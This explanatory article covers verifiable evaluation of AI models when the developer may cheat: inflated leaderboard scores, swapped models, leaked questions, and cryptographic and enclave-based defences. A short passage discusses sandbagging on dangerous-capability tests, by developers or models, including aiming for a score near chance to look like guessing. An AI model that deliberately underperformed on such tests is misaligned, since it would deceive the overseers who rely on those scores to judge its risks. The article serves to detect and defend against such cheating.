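# Verifiable model evaluation when the evaluated party may be dishonest

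## What a benchmark score claims and how it can be faked

A benchmark is a set of tasks with a rule for marking the answers. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) use benchmarks to compare models. A model answers a few hundred questions in mathematics, law or programming, and a program marks the answers and usually gives the result as a percentage. AI companies advertise new models with these scores, and *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) points out that other companies rely on scores from programming tests when they choose what to buy. Governments and safety researchers run related tests of whether a model could help somebody make a weapon or break into a network.

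The company that reports a score often sells the model too, and outsiders usually cannot check the report. Verifiable evaluation gives them ways to check it, using methods from cryptography, hardware security and auditing, some of them very new. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) describe what they believe to be the first test of one organisation's proprietary model on another organisation's closed benchmark inside hardware that hid the model and the benchmark from the other party.

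An evaluation involves three parties. The developer is the party whose model is being tested, and may be dishonest. The evaluator supplies the test and is responsible for running and scoring it. A verifier is anyone who later checks the published evidence, such as a user, regulator or rival. One organisation can hold two of these roles. For example, a developer that tests its own model and announces the result is also the evaluator.

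### The parts of a score

"Model M scored R on test T" looks like a statement about two things and a number. It leaves at least seven things unsaid.

A benchmark score depends most basically on the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produces and that determine how the model behaves. A product name rarely identifies one set of weights, because developers train many variants and save copies (checkpoints) during training. The score also depends on the system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes every question. The same weights produce different answers when the prompt asks for brevity than when it asks for long reasoning and a check of the result. Sampling settings control randomness. A model assigns a probability to each possible next fragment of text, and the temperature setting controls how often a fragment other than the likeliest is chosen. Limits on answer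 length can also affect the score.

The harness is the code that feeds the model tasks, gives it tools and collects its answers. On a programming test, it determines whether the model can run its own code and read the error messages before submitting. *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* (Marie, 2026) examines a week in September 2026 when Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all released models. By the published scores, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 was the best of them at agentic programming, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6. Marie did not believe it. He objected that such scores come with very little information about the harness, prompts, tools or sampling, so two scores may not measure the same thing.

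The questions also need to be specified, since tests come in versions and subsets and some questions are wrong. OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, in August 2024 and retired it in February 2026. Ganhotra considers the retirement the most visible case of a wider problem with leaked questions and faulty reference answers, and asks leaderboards to publish a second score on any cleaner subset.

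The scoring code can affect a benchmark score as much as the model does. In April 2025, the testing firm Artificial Analysis began to accept multiple-choice replies in the form "The best answer is A", which its program had previously marked as incorrect. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that Meta's Llama 4 Scout then rose from 36 to 43 on the firm's index without any change to the model, while the larger Llama 4 Maverick rose only from 49 to 50.

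Finally, the number of attempts can mean two things. A model may get several tries at each question and receive credit if any succeeds. The developer may also run the whole test several times, or on several model variants, and report one result.

Written out in full, an honest claim would read something like "Weights with this fingerprint, under this system prompt and these sampling settings, in this version of the harness, answered 300 of these 500 questions correctly according to this script, with one try per question. This was the third of three runs, and the other two runs gave 291 and 305." Someone can cheat on any of these details.

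### Six tools

The evidence that can hold a developer to such a claim draws on a handful of technical devices.

A hash is a short string that a public procedure computes from a file of any size. Changing one digit in the weights produces an entirely different hash. Nobody knows a practical way to construct two files with the same hash under a modern procedure.

A digital signature is a value that the holder of a private key computes from a message. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder signed exactly this message. The check passes whether or not the message is true, so a signature establishes only who vouched for the message.

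A commitment is a published value that fixes a secret now so that others can check it later. Usually the owner hashes the secret together with a random string (a salt) and publishes the hash. The salt stops outsiders from testing guesses at the secret against the hash. When the owner reveals the secret and the salt, anyone can recompute the hash and compare it with the published one.

An enclave, also called a trusted execution environment, is an isolated part of a computer with encrypted memory that the machine's operator cannot read or alter. According to Trask and colleagues, the company that runs the computer and the company that made the chip would have to collude to break this protection.

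Attestation addresses the risk that a computer's operator could claim to run the program a customer requested, but run a different one and return false results. An attestation is a statement of which software the enclave has loaded, signed with a key rooted in the chip. An outsider checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the hashes in the statement with those of the software they expect.

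A zero-knowledge proof is a piece of data showing that a computation was correct without revealing its secret inputs. A developer could in principle use one to prove that private weights with a published hash produce a given answer. This needs no special hardware, but it takes a lot of extra computation.

### Seven ways to cheat

| What the developer does | Part of the claim under attack | Evidence that would exclude it |
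|---|---|---|
| Invents the number | The result itself | An attested record of the run, a zero-knowledge proof, or a repeat run by somebody else |
| Tests a different model from the one named | Weights, system prompt | A commitment to the weights and prompt before the test, and attestation that the enclave loaded files with those hashes |
| Trains on the questions | Questions | Proof of order: a dated commitment to the weights that is older than the developer's first possible sight of the questions |
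| Alters the answers on their way to the evaluator | Path from model to scorer | Model and scorer inside one attested enclave, or hidden check questions to which the evaluator already knows the model's true reply |
| Tampers with the scorer | Scoring code | A commitment to the scoring code, attestation that this code ran, and saved answers that a verifier can mark again |
| Runs many attempts and reports the best | Number of attempts | A public register that lists every run before anyone knows its result and from which nobody can quietly delete |
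| Serves users another model after the test | Link between test and product | Attestation from the machines that serve users, or regular comparison of their output with that of the tested weights |

Which of these seven methods a developer can use depends on who runs the test and where. A developer that tests its own model on its own machines can use all of them. If the evaluator sends questions to the developer's programming interface (API) and scores the replies itself, the developer can no longer invent the number or tamper with the scorer. It can still put another model behind the interface or edit the replies, and it can now read the questions, which Trask and colleagues note an API exposes to the model's owner in plain text. The evaluator could instead run the weights on its own machines, which would also keep the questions private. But owners of frontier models guard their weights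 closely, and Trask and colleagues know of no outside evaluator that has received an unprotected copy so that a benchmark could stay secret.

The remedies differ in when they have to start. An attested record made during the run can rule out an invented number, altered answers and a tampered scorer, and much of the technical literature is about producing such a record. It doesn't cover what the developer trained on beforehand, which calls for a commitment before the run, or runs the developer never disclosed, which call for a register of runs. Checking what the company later serves to customers requires monitoring after the run. Training on benchmark data is not rare; Trask and colleagues cite strong evidence of leaked benchmark data in roughly half of 31 models. A scorer can also be flawed without being tampered with. Buntz (2026) reports in *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks*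 that the team got full marks on six tests without solving a task.

### The best of 27 honest runs

Running many attempts and reporting the best is the odd one out in the table, because it needs no false statement about any single run. Suppose a model answers 60 percent of all questions of some type correctly, and a test contains 500 of them. One run of the test has a standard error of

√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.6 × 0.4 / 500) ≈ 0.022,

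or 2.2 percentage points. Now let the developer have 27 variants, all exactly as good as one another. It runs each once and publishes the highest score. The largest of 27 independent draws from a normal distribution lies on average about 2.0 standard errors above the mean, so the published figure will be around 64.4 percent, which is 4.4 points too high. All 27 runs were genuine, and the winning one would pass any check of its hardware, its weights or its scoring.

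Trying two variants adds 1.2 points, ten adds 3.4, and a hundred adds only 5.5, so the early attempts add the most. The gain can reverse a ranking. A competitor whose model truly answers 63 percent correctly, and who runs the test once, would score lower about seven times in ten.

The calculation assumes that chance affects each variant's score independently. It overstates the gain from cheating when the variants all answer the same questions, because variants of one model tend to fail on the same hard questions and so their scores differ less. Longer tests also reduce the gain, since with 2,000 questions both the standard error and the gain halve. The most reliable remedy is to test the winner again on fresh questions, where its expected score returns to 60.

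### The dispute over Chatbot Arena

Meta had 27 unreleased variants on the public ranking site Chatbot Arena in the run-up to the release of its Llama 4 models in April 2025, according to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025). Anyone can type a prompt on the site, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The operators (first the group LMSYS, later under the names LMArena and Arena) turn the votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each AI model *i* a strength π<sub>i</sub> and sets the probability that *i* beats *j* at π<sub>i</sub>/(π<sub>i</sub> + π<sub>j</sub>).

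The study covered about 2 million of these contests, 243 models and 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. The operators do not include private variants in the data they release, so the researchers collected some 5,800 random contests from the live site between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had made them. When a model repeatedly named the same company, they credited it to that company. They admit that this method is approximate, and the abstract of the NeurIPS 2025 version, also titled *The Leaderboard Illusion*, attributes the 27 variants only to "one provider". Using the same method, they counted ten private variants from Google, one from the start-up Reka and none from any academic laboratory. Meta's total was 43 when they included the separate leaderboard for images.

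Singh and colleagues argue that picking the best of N variants breaks the rating model's assumption that each rating is an unbiased estimate of strength. The largest of N noisy estimates has a higher expected value than any single one, as in the 500-question example. They also tried it by entering two identical copies of a small model under different aliases. The copies received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two different checkpoints of a larger model received 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

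Many of the authors work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and the study began because they suspected that the site was showing one of Cohere's models too rarely. That is a reason to look closely at the operators' answer, LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, which disputes the size of the effect, its fairness and the charge of secrecy.

LMArena has the better case on the size of the bias, where it disputes the paper's most striking figure. A summary in the paper gives the simulated gain from testing ten variants as about 100 points, while the main text gives about 50 points from twenty. LMArena replied that the simulation drew from bell curves whose width was chosen arbitrarily, so the result reflects that choice and nothing about the site. Its own estimate is a bias of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes arrive.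 It also objected that the two identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals and so did not differ. This is true, but it does not help the operators much, since a provider exploits such chance differences by entering twice. If the paper's intervals of roughly ±21 points are 95 percent intervals, the standard error was near 11 points, and the best of 27 identical copies would have scored about 21 points too high at that stage. Selection bias on the Arena therefore looks real, modest and temporary, provided that voting continues after release. LMArena adds that a provider who finds a truly better variant by testing has done nothing wrong, which is fair if the provider releases that variant.

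LMArena says that any provider may enter as many variants as capacity allows, and that it had tested nine for Cohere itself since January 2025, more than for OpenAI or xAI. The rules that LMSYS (2024) published on March 1 of that year did describe anonymous tests of unreleased models, with results going privately to the provider, but they were less clear about whether a provider could run many at once. In its reply, LMArena promised to state this explicitly in a future policy, which suggests that a smaller company might not have known.

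Singh and colleagues also raised a complaint closer to training on the test questions. They estimate that OpenAI and Google each received around a fifth of all the prompts that users typed into the site, and 7.3 percent of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January 2025. They trained three copies of a model on data mixes containing 0, 30 and 70 percent Arena data. Against a fixed opponent on ArenaHard, a set of 500 prompts from the site, these won 23.5, 42.7 and 49.9 percent of comparisons, while their results on a general knowledge test fell slightly. LMArena answered that ArenaHard is a static test with an AI judge, so the experiment does not measure gains on the live site. This objection calls into question the size of the gain, but not the claim that training on Arena data can raise a model's score.

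Of the five proposed reforms, the first two were to publish every private score permanently and to cap the number of private variants per provider. LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* (2025), dated September 8, adopted neither. It did state that all providers may test multiple variants, promise a public list of retired models, and introduce a "preliminary" mark for scores based on pre-release votes, which stays until enough fresh votes come in. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), dated April 30, added that nobody can stop the test of a public model once it has begun. Arena's later, undated *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* still lets providers try several unreleased variants, see the results privately and withdraw. Neither Arena text requires a provider to disclose how many variants it tried, so a verifier who reads the leaderboard today can tell whether a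 score is fresh but not how many attempts were behind it.

### Llama 4 Maverick

The best-known case of a model being advertised with another model's score comes from the same leaderboard. When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, it advertised an Arena rating of 1417, which was second place. According to The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025), researchers then found in Meta's small print that the rating belonged to an "experimental chat version" tuned for conversation. The public could not download that version. The Decoder reported on April 12 that the downloadable version ranked 32nd when the Arena's operators tested it, but cautioned that score differences between models on the site are often marginal.

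LMArena said that Meta "should have made it clearer" that this was a custom model. Meta's spokesperson replied that "we experiment with all types of custom variants" and said the model was a chat-optimised version that also did well on the site. Meta's head of generative AI, Ahmad Al-Dahle, denied a separate rumour that the company had trained on test questions. The Verge and Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* both noted that the rules did not expressly forbid custom versions, which gave Meta a defence. The practical harm, as the independent researcher Simon Willison told The Verge, was that he couldn't "even use the model that they got a high score on."

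Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later gave a less guarded account. He told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit." Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'* quotes him more fully, as saying that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. LeCun was leaving on bad terms, and The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* notes his earlier statement that he had almost nothing to do with the company's language models after the first Llama. His remark matters because it is an admission from inside Meta, but it is probably second-hand.

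Arena's policy of April 2026 addresses this for models that appear on the site shortly before release. The provider must confirm in writing that the tested and released models are identical, and Arena removes the score if it finds a difference. This written promise is weaker than a cryptographic commitment. If Meta had published a hash of the tested weights, anyone could have hashed the downloadable files and seen the mismatch within hours.

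### When the developer wants a low score

In all of these cases the developer gains from a high score. Tests for dangerous capabilities reverse this incentive. A developer whose model does well on questions about making pathogens may face delays, expensive safeguards or trouble with a regulator, so it is better off if the model does badly.

Most of the methods in the table can also be used to lower a score. The developer can submit weaker weights, write a system prompt that leads the model to refuse, leave useful tools out of the harness, or report the worst of 27 runs, which would be about 55.6 percent in the example. It can also train the model to fail on just these questions. Researchers call deliberate underperformance sandbagging, whether it originates with the developer or the model.

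Understating a model's ability is easier than overstating it. If the questions were new and the answers genuine, a high score shows that the model can do at least what it did on the test, but a low score doesn't show the limit of its ability, since any model can produce wrong answers. Attestation that a given program ran and returned given replies can therefore be strong evidence of ability when the score is high, but when the score is low it shows only that the ability did not appear on that occasion. Crude cheating may still be detectable. On a long test with four options per question, guessing yields about 25 percent, so a model that scores 5 percent has almost certainly identified the right answers in order to avoid them. A careful cheat would aim for 25 percent to look like a model that was guessing. For a low score to count as evidence of inability, the evaluator needs to control the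 prompt, the tools and the number of attempts, which a developer seeking a high score would already have set generously.

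## Fixing the model, the questions and the rules before the run

Several ways of faking a score depend on a late choice. The developer picks the model after seeing the questions, or picks the run after seeing the results. The defence is to make these choices early, in public, and in an order that anyone can check:

1. The developer commits to the weights, the tokenizer (the component that cuts text into the fragments a model reads), the system prompt, the inference code that runs the model, and the sampling settings.
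2. The evaluator commits to the question pool, the answer key and the scoring code.
3. Both sign a statement of how many attempts the developer has, how the attempts combine into one score, and what happens when a run breaks off.
4. They register all of this in a public log and name a future output of a public random source. When that output appears, it determines which questions the model will face.
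5. The evaluator logs the start of every run before anyone knows its result, and later logs the result under the same run number.
6. After the run, the evaluator publishes the questions, answers and code, or opens a random sample to auditors if the rest has to stay secret.

### Committing to the model and the questions

The developer has to commit to the model before seeing the questions. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) shows how a developer can cheat otherwise. In its example, an insurer uses a model to approve or deny claims and has to prove to an auditor that the model is accurate. The insurer trains the model on every audit case with the correct label, and adds almost identical cases labelled "deny" around each one. A decision tree trained on this data gets the audit cases right and denies nearly everybody else. In the experiments,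 a model could score over 99 percent on the audit set and less than 30 percent on fresh cases, even though the cryptographic proof of accuracy was valid. Knowing only part of the audit set was sometimes enough to cheat. Six of the nine published certification schemes that Luck and colleagues examined were at least partly vulnerable. The reason for committing first also applies to large language models, though the accuracy gap may differ from the 70 points found with a small classifier.

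A developer who commits only to the weights can still change the prompts, the software or the scoring. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) recommends a record for each run that gives the versions of the model and tokenizer, hashes of the prompt and dataset, the exact software image, the engine and driver versions, and the code that extracts and scores the answers. An automatic check should reject any record that identifies a version only as "main", because the files under that label can change. Hashing all this takes little time. Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff (2026), in *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party*, measured 400 MiB per second on a laptop, or about 40 minutes for a terabyte of weights.

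A plain hash doesn't hide a short answer, because anyone can hash every possible answer and see which one matches. A four-option question takes at most four tries, and a whole number below 1,000 takes at most a thousand. Attackers also keep precomputed tables of hashes for common strings (rainbow tables). *Hashmarks* (Bricman, 2023) considers such attacks on a scheme that publishes hashed answers so that outsiders can test models on dangerous subjects without seeing the solutions. The scheme can't fully prevent these attacks, because outsiders must be able to check a model's answers against the hashes, and they can check their own guesses the same way.

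An evaluator who only needs to fix the answers until a later date can prevent such guessing with a salt of, say, 32 random bytes. Each question should have its own salt, so that opening one commitment doesn't help anyone guess the others.

### Drawing the questions

Suppose the pool contains 10,000 questions and the test uses 500 of them. The developer has got hold of 1,000 questions and answers all of these correctly, and it scores 60 percent on the rest. If it can steer the draw, all 500 questions will be ones it knows, and it scores 100 percent, a gain of 40 points. Under a random draw it expects to know only 50 of the 500, so its expected score is

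(50 × 1 + 450 × 0.6) / 500 = 0.64,

and the leak is worth 4 points. A lucky draw doesn't change this much. The number of known questions has a standard deviation of about 6.5, and each known question adds 0.08 points on average. The developer will know 63 or more in roughly 3 percent of draws, and with 63 its expected gain is still only 5 points. The expected gain is simply the share of the pool that leaked times the share of questions the model would otherwise get wrong, here 0.1 × 0.4. Random drawing therefore does nothing against a developer who has the whole pool.

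Neither side can make the draw alone, since the other would have to trust it. A randomness beacon solves this by publishing a random number on a fixed schedule. According to *SoK* (2022), a survey of such beacons, nobody should be able to predict the next number, bias it or prevent it from appearing, and anyone should be able to verify it afterwards. The American standards agency NIST runs a beacon, but *Cryptocurrency Smart Contracts for Distributed Consensus of Public Randomness* (2019) points out that the owner of such a beacon, or an intruder, could influence or predict its numbers. Karamuk and colleagues instead use drand, a network whose members jointly sign a new value every three seconds. Nobody can obtain a value early unless enough members collude, and each round has only one valid value.

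Couteau, Melissaris and Paris (2026) suggest in *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* that a lottery result could also supply the randomness. In one version of their scheme, a shared program turns a random string into a question, so there is no stored pool of questions that could leak. Once the lottery has supplied the string, any number of auditors can generate the same test. This works only for questions that a program can write, and Couteau and colleagues concede that evaluators rarely want to know how a model does on synthetic data for its own sake.

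NoCherry, a system built by Karamuk and colleagues, is designed to audit a private question set. The owner commits to every question and the beacon selects which ones the owner must show, but the same mechanism could pick the questions for a test. Anyone can recompute the selection from the beacon's value and the hash of the commitment. However, changing one salt changes the hash and therefore the selection, so an owner can register many versions and keep the one with the best draw. If ten of 1,000 questions are bad, a random tenth misses all of them 35 percent of the time. If the owner secretly registers five versions and shows only the luckiest, the chance of hiding all ten rises to 88 percent.

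To prevent this, the verifier fixes a name for the audit in advance and chooses several independent servers that must each confirm the commitment. A server accepts only one commitment per name, so a single honest server can block a second version. The owner could still look at its draw, claim that one of the servers had been down, and start again under another name. The verifier therefore checks directly with the servers which commitments they hold. If any server has a signed commitment under the original name, the owner must complete that audit or fail it, and any selected question that the owner doesn't produce counts as failed. A genuine fault at one server also fails the audit, but a more lenient rule would let a dishonest owner claim a fault to get a new draw.

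### Logging the start of every run

If the evaluator logs the start of each run, a run without a result stands out. A register of finished results would not have revealed the 27 variants that Meta tried on Chatbot Arena, because a developer could log the best and leave out the others. The entry has to come before the first answer, since a developer who can watch the score during the run could otherwise stop a bad run at question 200 and blame a network failure.

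The rules must also state how to score a missing result. If failed runs carry no penalty, a dishonest party is likely to make bad runs fail. Cruz and Aji (2026), in *LLM Olympiad*, propose allowing no retries, with perhaps one exception for a temporary infrastructure fault, and deciding in advance how to score timeouts. Where answers vary from run to run, the organisers would also set the number of runs and the way to combine their results. If they found a bug in the scorer, they would disclose it, fix it and rerun every model. Cruz and Aji propose these rules for an exam with sealed questions and models frozen beforehand, which they have not yet held.

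Psychologists adopted a similar practice called preregistration, in which researchers publish their hypotheses and planned analyses before an experiment. *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* (2021) describes it as a guard against reporting only the experiments with welcome results, and mentions several machine-learning workshops that had already tried it.

A transparency log makes it difficult to delete an entry without being noticed. The operator hashes every entry, then repeatedly hashes the hashes in pairs until one value remains, the root of a Merkle tree. Changing any old entry changes the root. As the log grows, the operator can give a short proof that the new root still covers all the old entries in their old order, so a reader who kept an earlier root can detect a deletion. Web browsers rely on such logs to expose wrongly issued website certificates,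 and *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) recommends one for records of how an AI system assessed grant applications. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes a public registry of benchmark results, which would expose abandoned runs only if it also recorded the start of each run.

A developer can always test its model privately, keep those runs out of the log, and publish the best score. Leaderboards, buyers and regulators can make this pointless by ignoring any score without a log entry made before the run started. The questions must also be drawn after registration. Otherwise a developer could test 27 variants on them in private and then log one official run of the best one. If the questions haven't been drawn yet, private testing can show which variant is better, but not which one will be lucky on the 500 questions in the official run. The operator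 of the log must also check who is registering, because a developer could otherwise enter the same model under several names.

### Blind judges and blockchains

When questions have no fixed answer key, evaluators often ask another AI model to judge the replies. Knowing which model wrote a reply may influence the judge. *Who Verifies the Benchmark?* (Pardasani and Singh, August 2026) uses a commitment to fix the judge's score before the judge learns the name. The judge receives an anonymous reply, chooses a score and sends a salted hash of it to a program on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain jointly. Once the ledger has recorded the hash, the model that wrote the reply discloses its identity. The judge then reveals the score and the salt, and the program records the score as verified if they match the hash.

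In the pilot study, three models answered 58 questions, half of them factual and half political or about preferences. Seven models graded the stored replies with and without the name of the model that wrote them, and none graded its own. The name made little difference to scores on factual questions. On questions about the political conflict over computer chips, the judge GLM 5.1 scored Sarvam M's replies 7 points higher when shown the name (p = 0.025). Showing the name also raised Llama 3.3 70B's scores for GPT OSS 120B by 1.56 points on nine political questions (p = 0.003).

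This is weak evidence. The results for the two broad categories cover 36 combinations of judge, author and category. Three have a p-value below 0.05, when chance would produce about two, and none of the three would remain significant after a standard correction for multiple comparisons. The paper also defines the gap as the anonymous score minus the identified one. Under that definition the reported increases would be decreases, but the text consistently treats positive gaps as increases. Blind grading is still sensible because earlier studies that Pardasani and Singh cite found that judges favoured their own replies and those of related models.

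The hash shows when the judge fixed its score, but not what information the judge had then. The judge may have recognised the author's style, as Pardasani and Singh admit, or its operator may have privately given it the name. Their protocol also doesn't commit anyone to the model's weights or to the questions.

An ordinary transparency log could store the same hashes, but its operator could refuse an entry or show different readers different versions of the log until they compared roots. A public blockchain makes both harder because its computers have many separate owners. It can also enforce the order of the steps automatically and confiscate the deposit of anyone who commits and then fails to reveal. However, it adds fees and more complicated software. Pardasani and Singh ran their pilot on Anvil, a development tool that simulates a ledger, so the pilot shows that the code works but not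 that independent parties could rely on it. For most benchmarks, a transparency log would be enough if several independent organisations kept copies of its roots. A blockchain is worth using mainly when the parties can't agree on any such organisations or want automatic penalties.

### Public, held-out and single-use questions

Evaluators can publish their questions, keep one secret set for repeated use, or write a new set for each round.

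| Question set | Cost | Useful lifetime | What a verifier can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Low, since everyone can reuse it | Short, because developers can train on it from the day of release | Questions, answer key and scoring code |
| Held-out | One round of writing, then secure storage and supervised testing | Longer, but shrinks with every leak and every audit | The commitments and a random sample of questions |
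| Single-use | A new set for each round | One round | Everything, once the round is over |

Public questions are the easiest to criticise and repair, but scores on them become less reliable over time. Cruz and Aji cite an experiment in which researchers wrote new school mathematics problems to match a well-known public set, and some model families were up to 13 percent less accurate on the new problems.

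A held-out set delays this problem and makes outsiders depend on its owner, who may have interests of its own (OpenAI, for example, funded the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath). Random audits reduce that dependence, at least for widespread faults. Karamuk and colleagues calculate that opening a tenth of the questions finds at least one of fifty bad ones more than 99 percent of the time, but finds a single bad one only 10 percent of the time. Audits also expose the questions they open, so after seven audits that each open a fresh random tenth, more than half of the set will be exposed.

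*Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) argues that the fairest score requires questions that are written before a model's release, kept secret until the test, given to all models at the same time and then discarded. The paper calls this extremely demanding for the people who write the questions, and it also makes scores from different rounds hard to compare. The paper's prototype, PeerBench, mostly tests models as they arrive, which leaves the risk that a developer has already seen some questions when one of its earlier models took the test.

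Generating questions automatically can reduce their cost. *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat on Evaluation?* (2025) describes a benchmark that turns six months of recent scientific papers into questions about missing passages, the order of fragments and what comes next. These questions are easy to replace, but they test a narrow set of skills. For a single important decision, such as whether a model is safe to release, comparing results across years matters little and single-use questions are worth the expense. Anyone tracking progress over several years will probably have to accept a held-out set that slowly becomes less reliable.

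Whichever question set they use, evaluators can usually release more than a score. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) argues that developers should by default release detailed logs of their internal evaluations, restricting access where necessary. A verifier who has the saved answers and the committed scoring code can recompute the score.

### A commitment does not show what ran

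A developer can commit to one model and answer the questions with another. Every hash will still match when the developer opens the commitment, because the hash identifies the promised files and isn't tied to the computer that produced the answers. *Sealed bets on emerging research topics* (2026), which uses sealed lists to test forecasts about science, describes the general limit of sealing, which proves that a list existed at a certain date but not that the list is right.

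The evaluator can run the committed files itself if the weights are downloadable, but not if the model is closed and served through an API. For closed models, Cruz and Aji would ask the developer to commit to a version and would repeat a few questions during the test to catch sudden changes, but they acknowledge that this cannot detect hidden routing to another model. They would therefore report results for closed models separately, with weaker assurance. To treat closed and downloadable models equally, a verifier would need evidence from the machine itself that the committed files produced the answers.

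## Running the evaluation inside an attested enclave

An enclave can provide this evidence because its hardware signs a record of the software it loaded, and that software can hash the model before running it. *Attestable Audits*, by Christoph Schnabl and colleagues at the University of Cambridge, describes a protocol that uses an enclave to test a secret model on secret questions, on a rented machine whose owner neither side has to trust. The account below follows that protocol and fills in a few details it leaves open.

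### From boot to signed result

The machine's operator starts the enclave from an image, a file that contains an operating system and the program that will run the evaluation. As each layer of software loads, the platform hashes it and stores the hash, called a measurement, in a register that later software can't reset. One register often covers several layers:

new value = H(old value ‖ H(next layer)),

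where H is the hash function and ‖ joins two strings. The final value depends on every layer and on their order. An operator can still boot a doctored image, for example one that copies the weights to a disk or adds ten points to every score, but its measurements will differ from those of the agreed image. If the platform left one layer unmeasured, the operator could alter that layer and nobody would see a difference.

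The enclave then creates a fresh key pair. Anyone can encrypt a message to the enclave with the public key, while the private key never leaves the enclave's memory. If the parties instead used a key from the operator, the operator could decrypt the weights and questions, copy them, and pass them on to a real enclave without anyone noticing.

Next, the hardware signs a report:

report = Sign(measurements, public key, nonce).

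The report has to include the enclave's public key because the operator could otherwise present a genuine enclave's report with a key of his own. The nonce, a random number chosen by whoever checks the report, stops the operator from presenting an old one. An old report is often useless to a cheat because the matching private key disappeared when that enclave shut down, but it becomes dangerous if an attacker extracted the key through a flaw that the manufacturer has since fixed. Schnabl and colleagues leave replay prevention out of their protocol and note that a real implementation needs it.

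A verifier who reads the result a year later could not have chosen the nonce. The enclave could instead use as its nonce a hash of the log entry that registered the run, combined with the beacon value that selected the questions. The report then can't predate the selection of the questions, and it is tied to one registered run.

The developer and the evaluator each check the report before they send anything. They follow the signature through a chain of certificates to the manufacturer's root certificate, check that the manufacturer has not revoked any of them, and compare the nonce and the measurements with the values they expect. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) describes the chain for NVIDIA's graphics processors (GPUs), which has five certificates and starts from a secret that NVIDIA fuses into each chip. The user switches the GPU to the state in which it accepts work only after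 these checks. Someone who skips the signature check will accept a report that the operator typed by hand. Skipping the comparison of measurements is an easier mistake because the report is still genuine, but without that comparison the report shows only that some enclave ran some program.

The developer can now send the weights to the enclave. It generates a random key, encrypts the weights with it, and encrypts that key so that only the enclave can recover it. The evaluator does the same for the questions, answer key and scoring code. The encryption also reveals tampering, because decryption fails if an operator changes even one byte in transit. The enclave hashes the decrypted files and should compare the hashes with the commitments in the log before the test starts. This comparison catches a developer who committed to one model but uploaded another.

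The two sides also need protection from each other's programs. The evaluator's code could leak weights through the result, and the developer's code could read the answer key or overwrite the score. The enclave runs this code in a sandbox, a restricted environment without access to the rest of the enclave, and releases a single aggregated result. Without the sandbox, malicious code could make the enclave sign a false statement. The pseudocode in the paper puts the model and the audit code in the same sandbox, which protects the enclave from both but does not separate them from each other. This lack of separation matters less when the model's architecture is public, because standard code in the image can then run the model and the developer uploads only weights, not code.

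After the test, the hardware signs a second report, which should cover at least

Sign(measurements, H(weights), H(code), H(questions), H(result), run number).

The signed attestation must include a hash of the result. Schnabl and colleagues write that their attestation binds the model and the audit to the result, but in their pseudocode the enclave signs only the hashes of the model and the audit files and publishes the result separately. If someone implemented the pseudocode literally, the operator could publish any score next to a genuine signature. A hash of the model's saved answers is also worth including, so that an auditor who later receives them can check that they are the originals.

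Finally, the evaluator publishes the signed statement in the log under the run number. If the statement went only to the developer, the developer could hide a bad result.

### What a measurement stands for

A measurement is meaningless until someone connects it to a program. If it matches a value on the developer's website, that shows only that the developer ran the program whose measurement they posted. To know what ran, someone has to read the source code and confirm that it produces the measurement. A reproducible build makes this possible because anyone can compile the source to exactly the same bits and get the same measurement. Ordinary builds are rarely reproducible because build tools insert timestamps and download whichever version of a library is current.

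Reproducible builds are rare. Wilde, Gutfleisch and colleagues (2026), in *They don't care about this*, examined 115 enclave deployments on platforms including Intel's and AMD's, and found that 91 percent were not reproducible. In 80 percent, the source code, a reference build, or both were missing. So for most of these deployments, outsiders could not use a valid attestation to find out what the program did.

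Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, on which Schnabl and colleagues built their prototype, have the same weakness. According to *Bootstrapping Mutual Attestation with Kleene's Second Recursion Theorem* (2026), the usual way of building a Nitro image is generally not reproducible. The paper solves this by pinning every dependency by its hash and building the image with Nix, a tool for reproducible builds. Schnabl and colleagues promise that anyone can rebuild their evaluation environment from the published image and build scripts, but on Nitro this is true only if the build takes similar precautions.

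A company that wants to keep its source code secret can use an attested build instead. In *Attestable Audit* (2026), a different system despite its name, an enclave hashes the source code and the build settings, compiles the program, measures the output, and signs all three values. The verifier can then link the program's measurement to the hash of its source code. This is useful only if someone the verifier trusts has read the source code with that hash.

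The verifier also has to know what code the compiling enclave was running. *Kettle* (2026) notes that one existing tool, Automata Network's TEE Compile, does not specify how a verifier obtains a trustworthy reference measurement for its enclave. The verifier can solve this by rebuilding the compiling enclave from public source, comparing the measurement, and adding it to a list of accepted values. An attested build therefore reduces the need for reproducible builds to one small program. An evaluation can usually avoid this complication because the program that receives the files, runs the test and signs the result needs no secrets, so it can be open source and reproducible. The weights and questions arrive encrypted after the enclave has started.

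### Tying the GPU to the CPU

Large models run on GPUs, which the CPU's report doesn't automatically cover. As *C8s* (2026) explains, a GPU in NVIDIA's confidential mode needs a CPU that supports enclaves, and trust starts from the CPU. The GPU produces its own report, which shows that it is genuine and in confidential mode.

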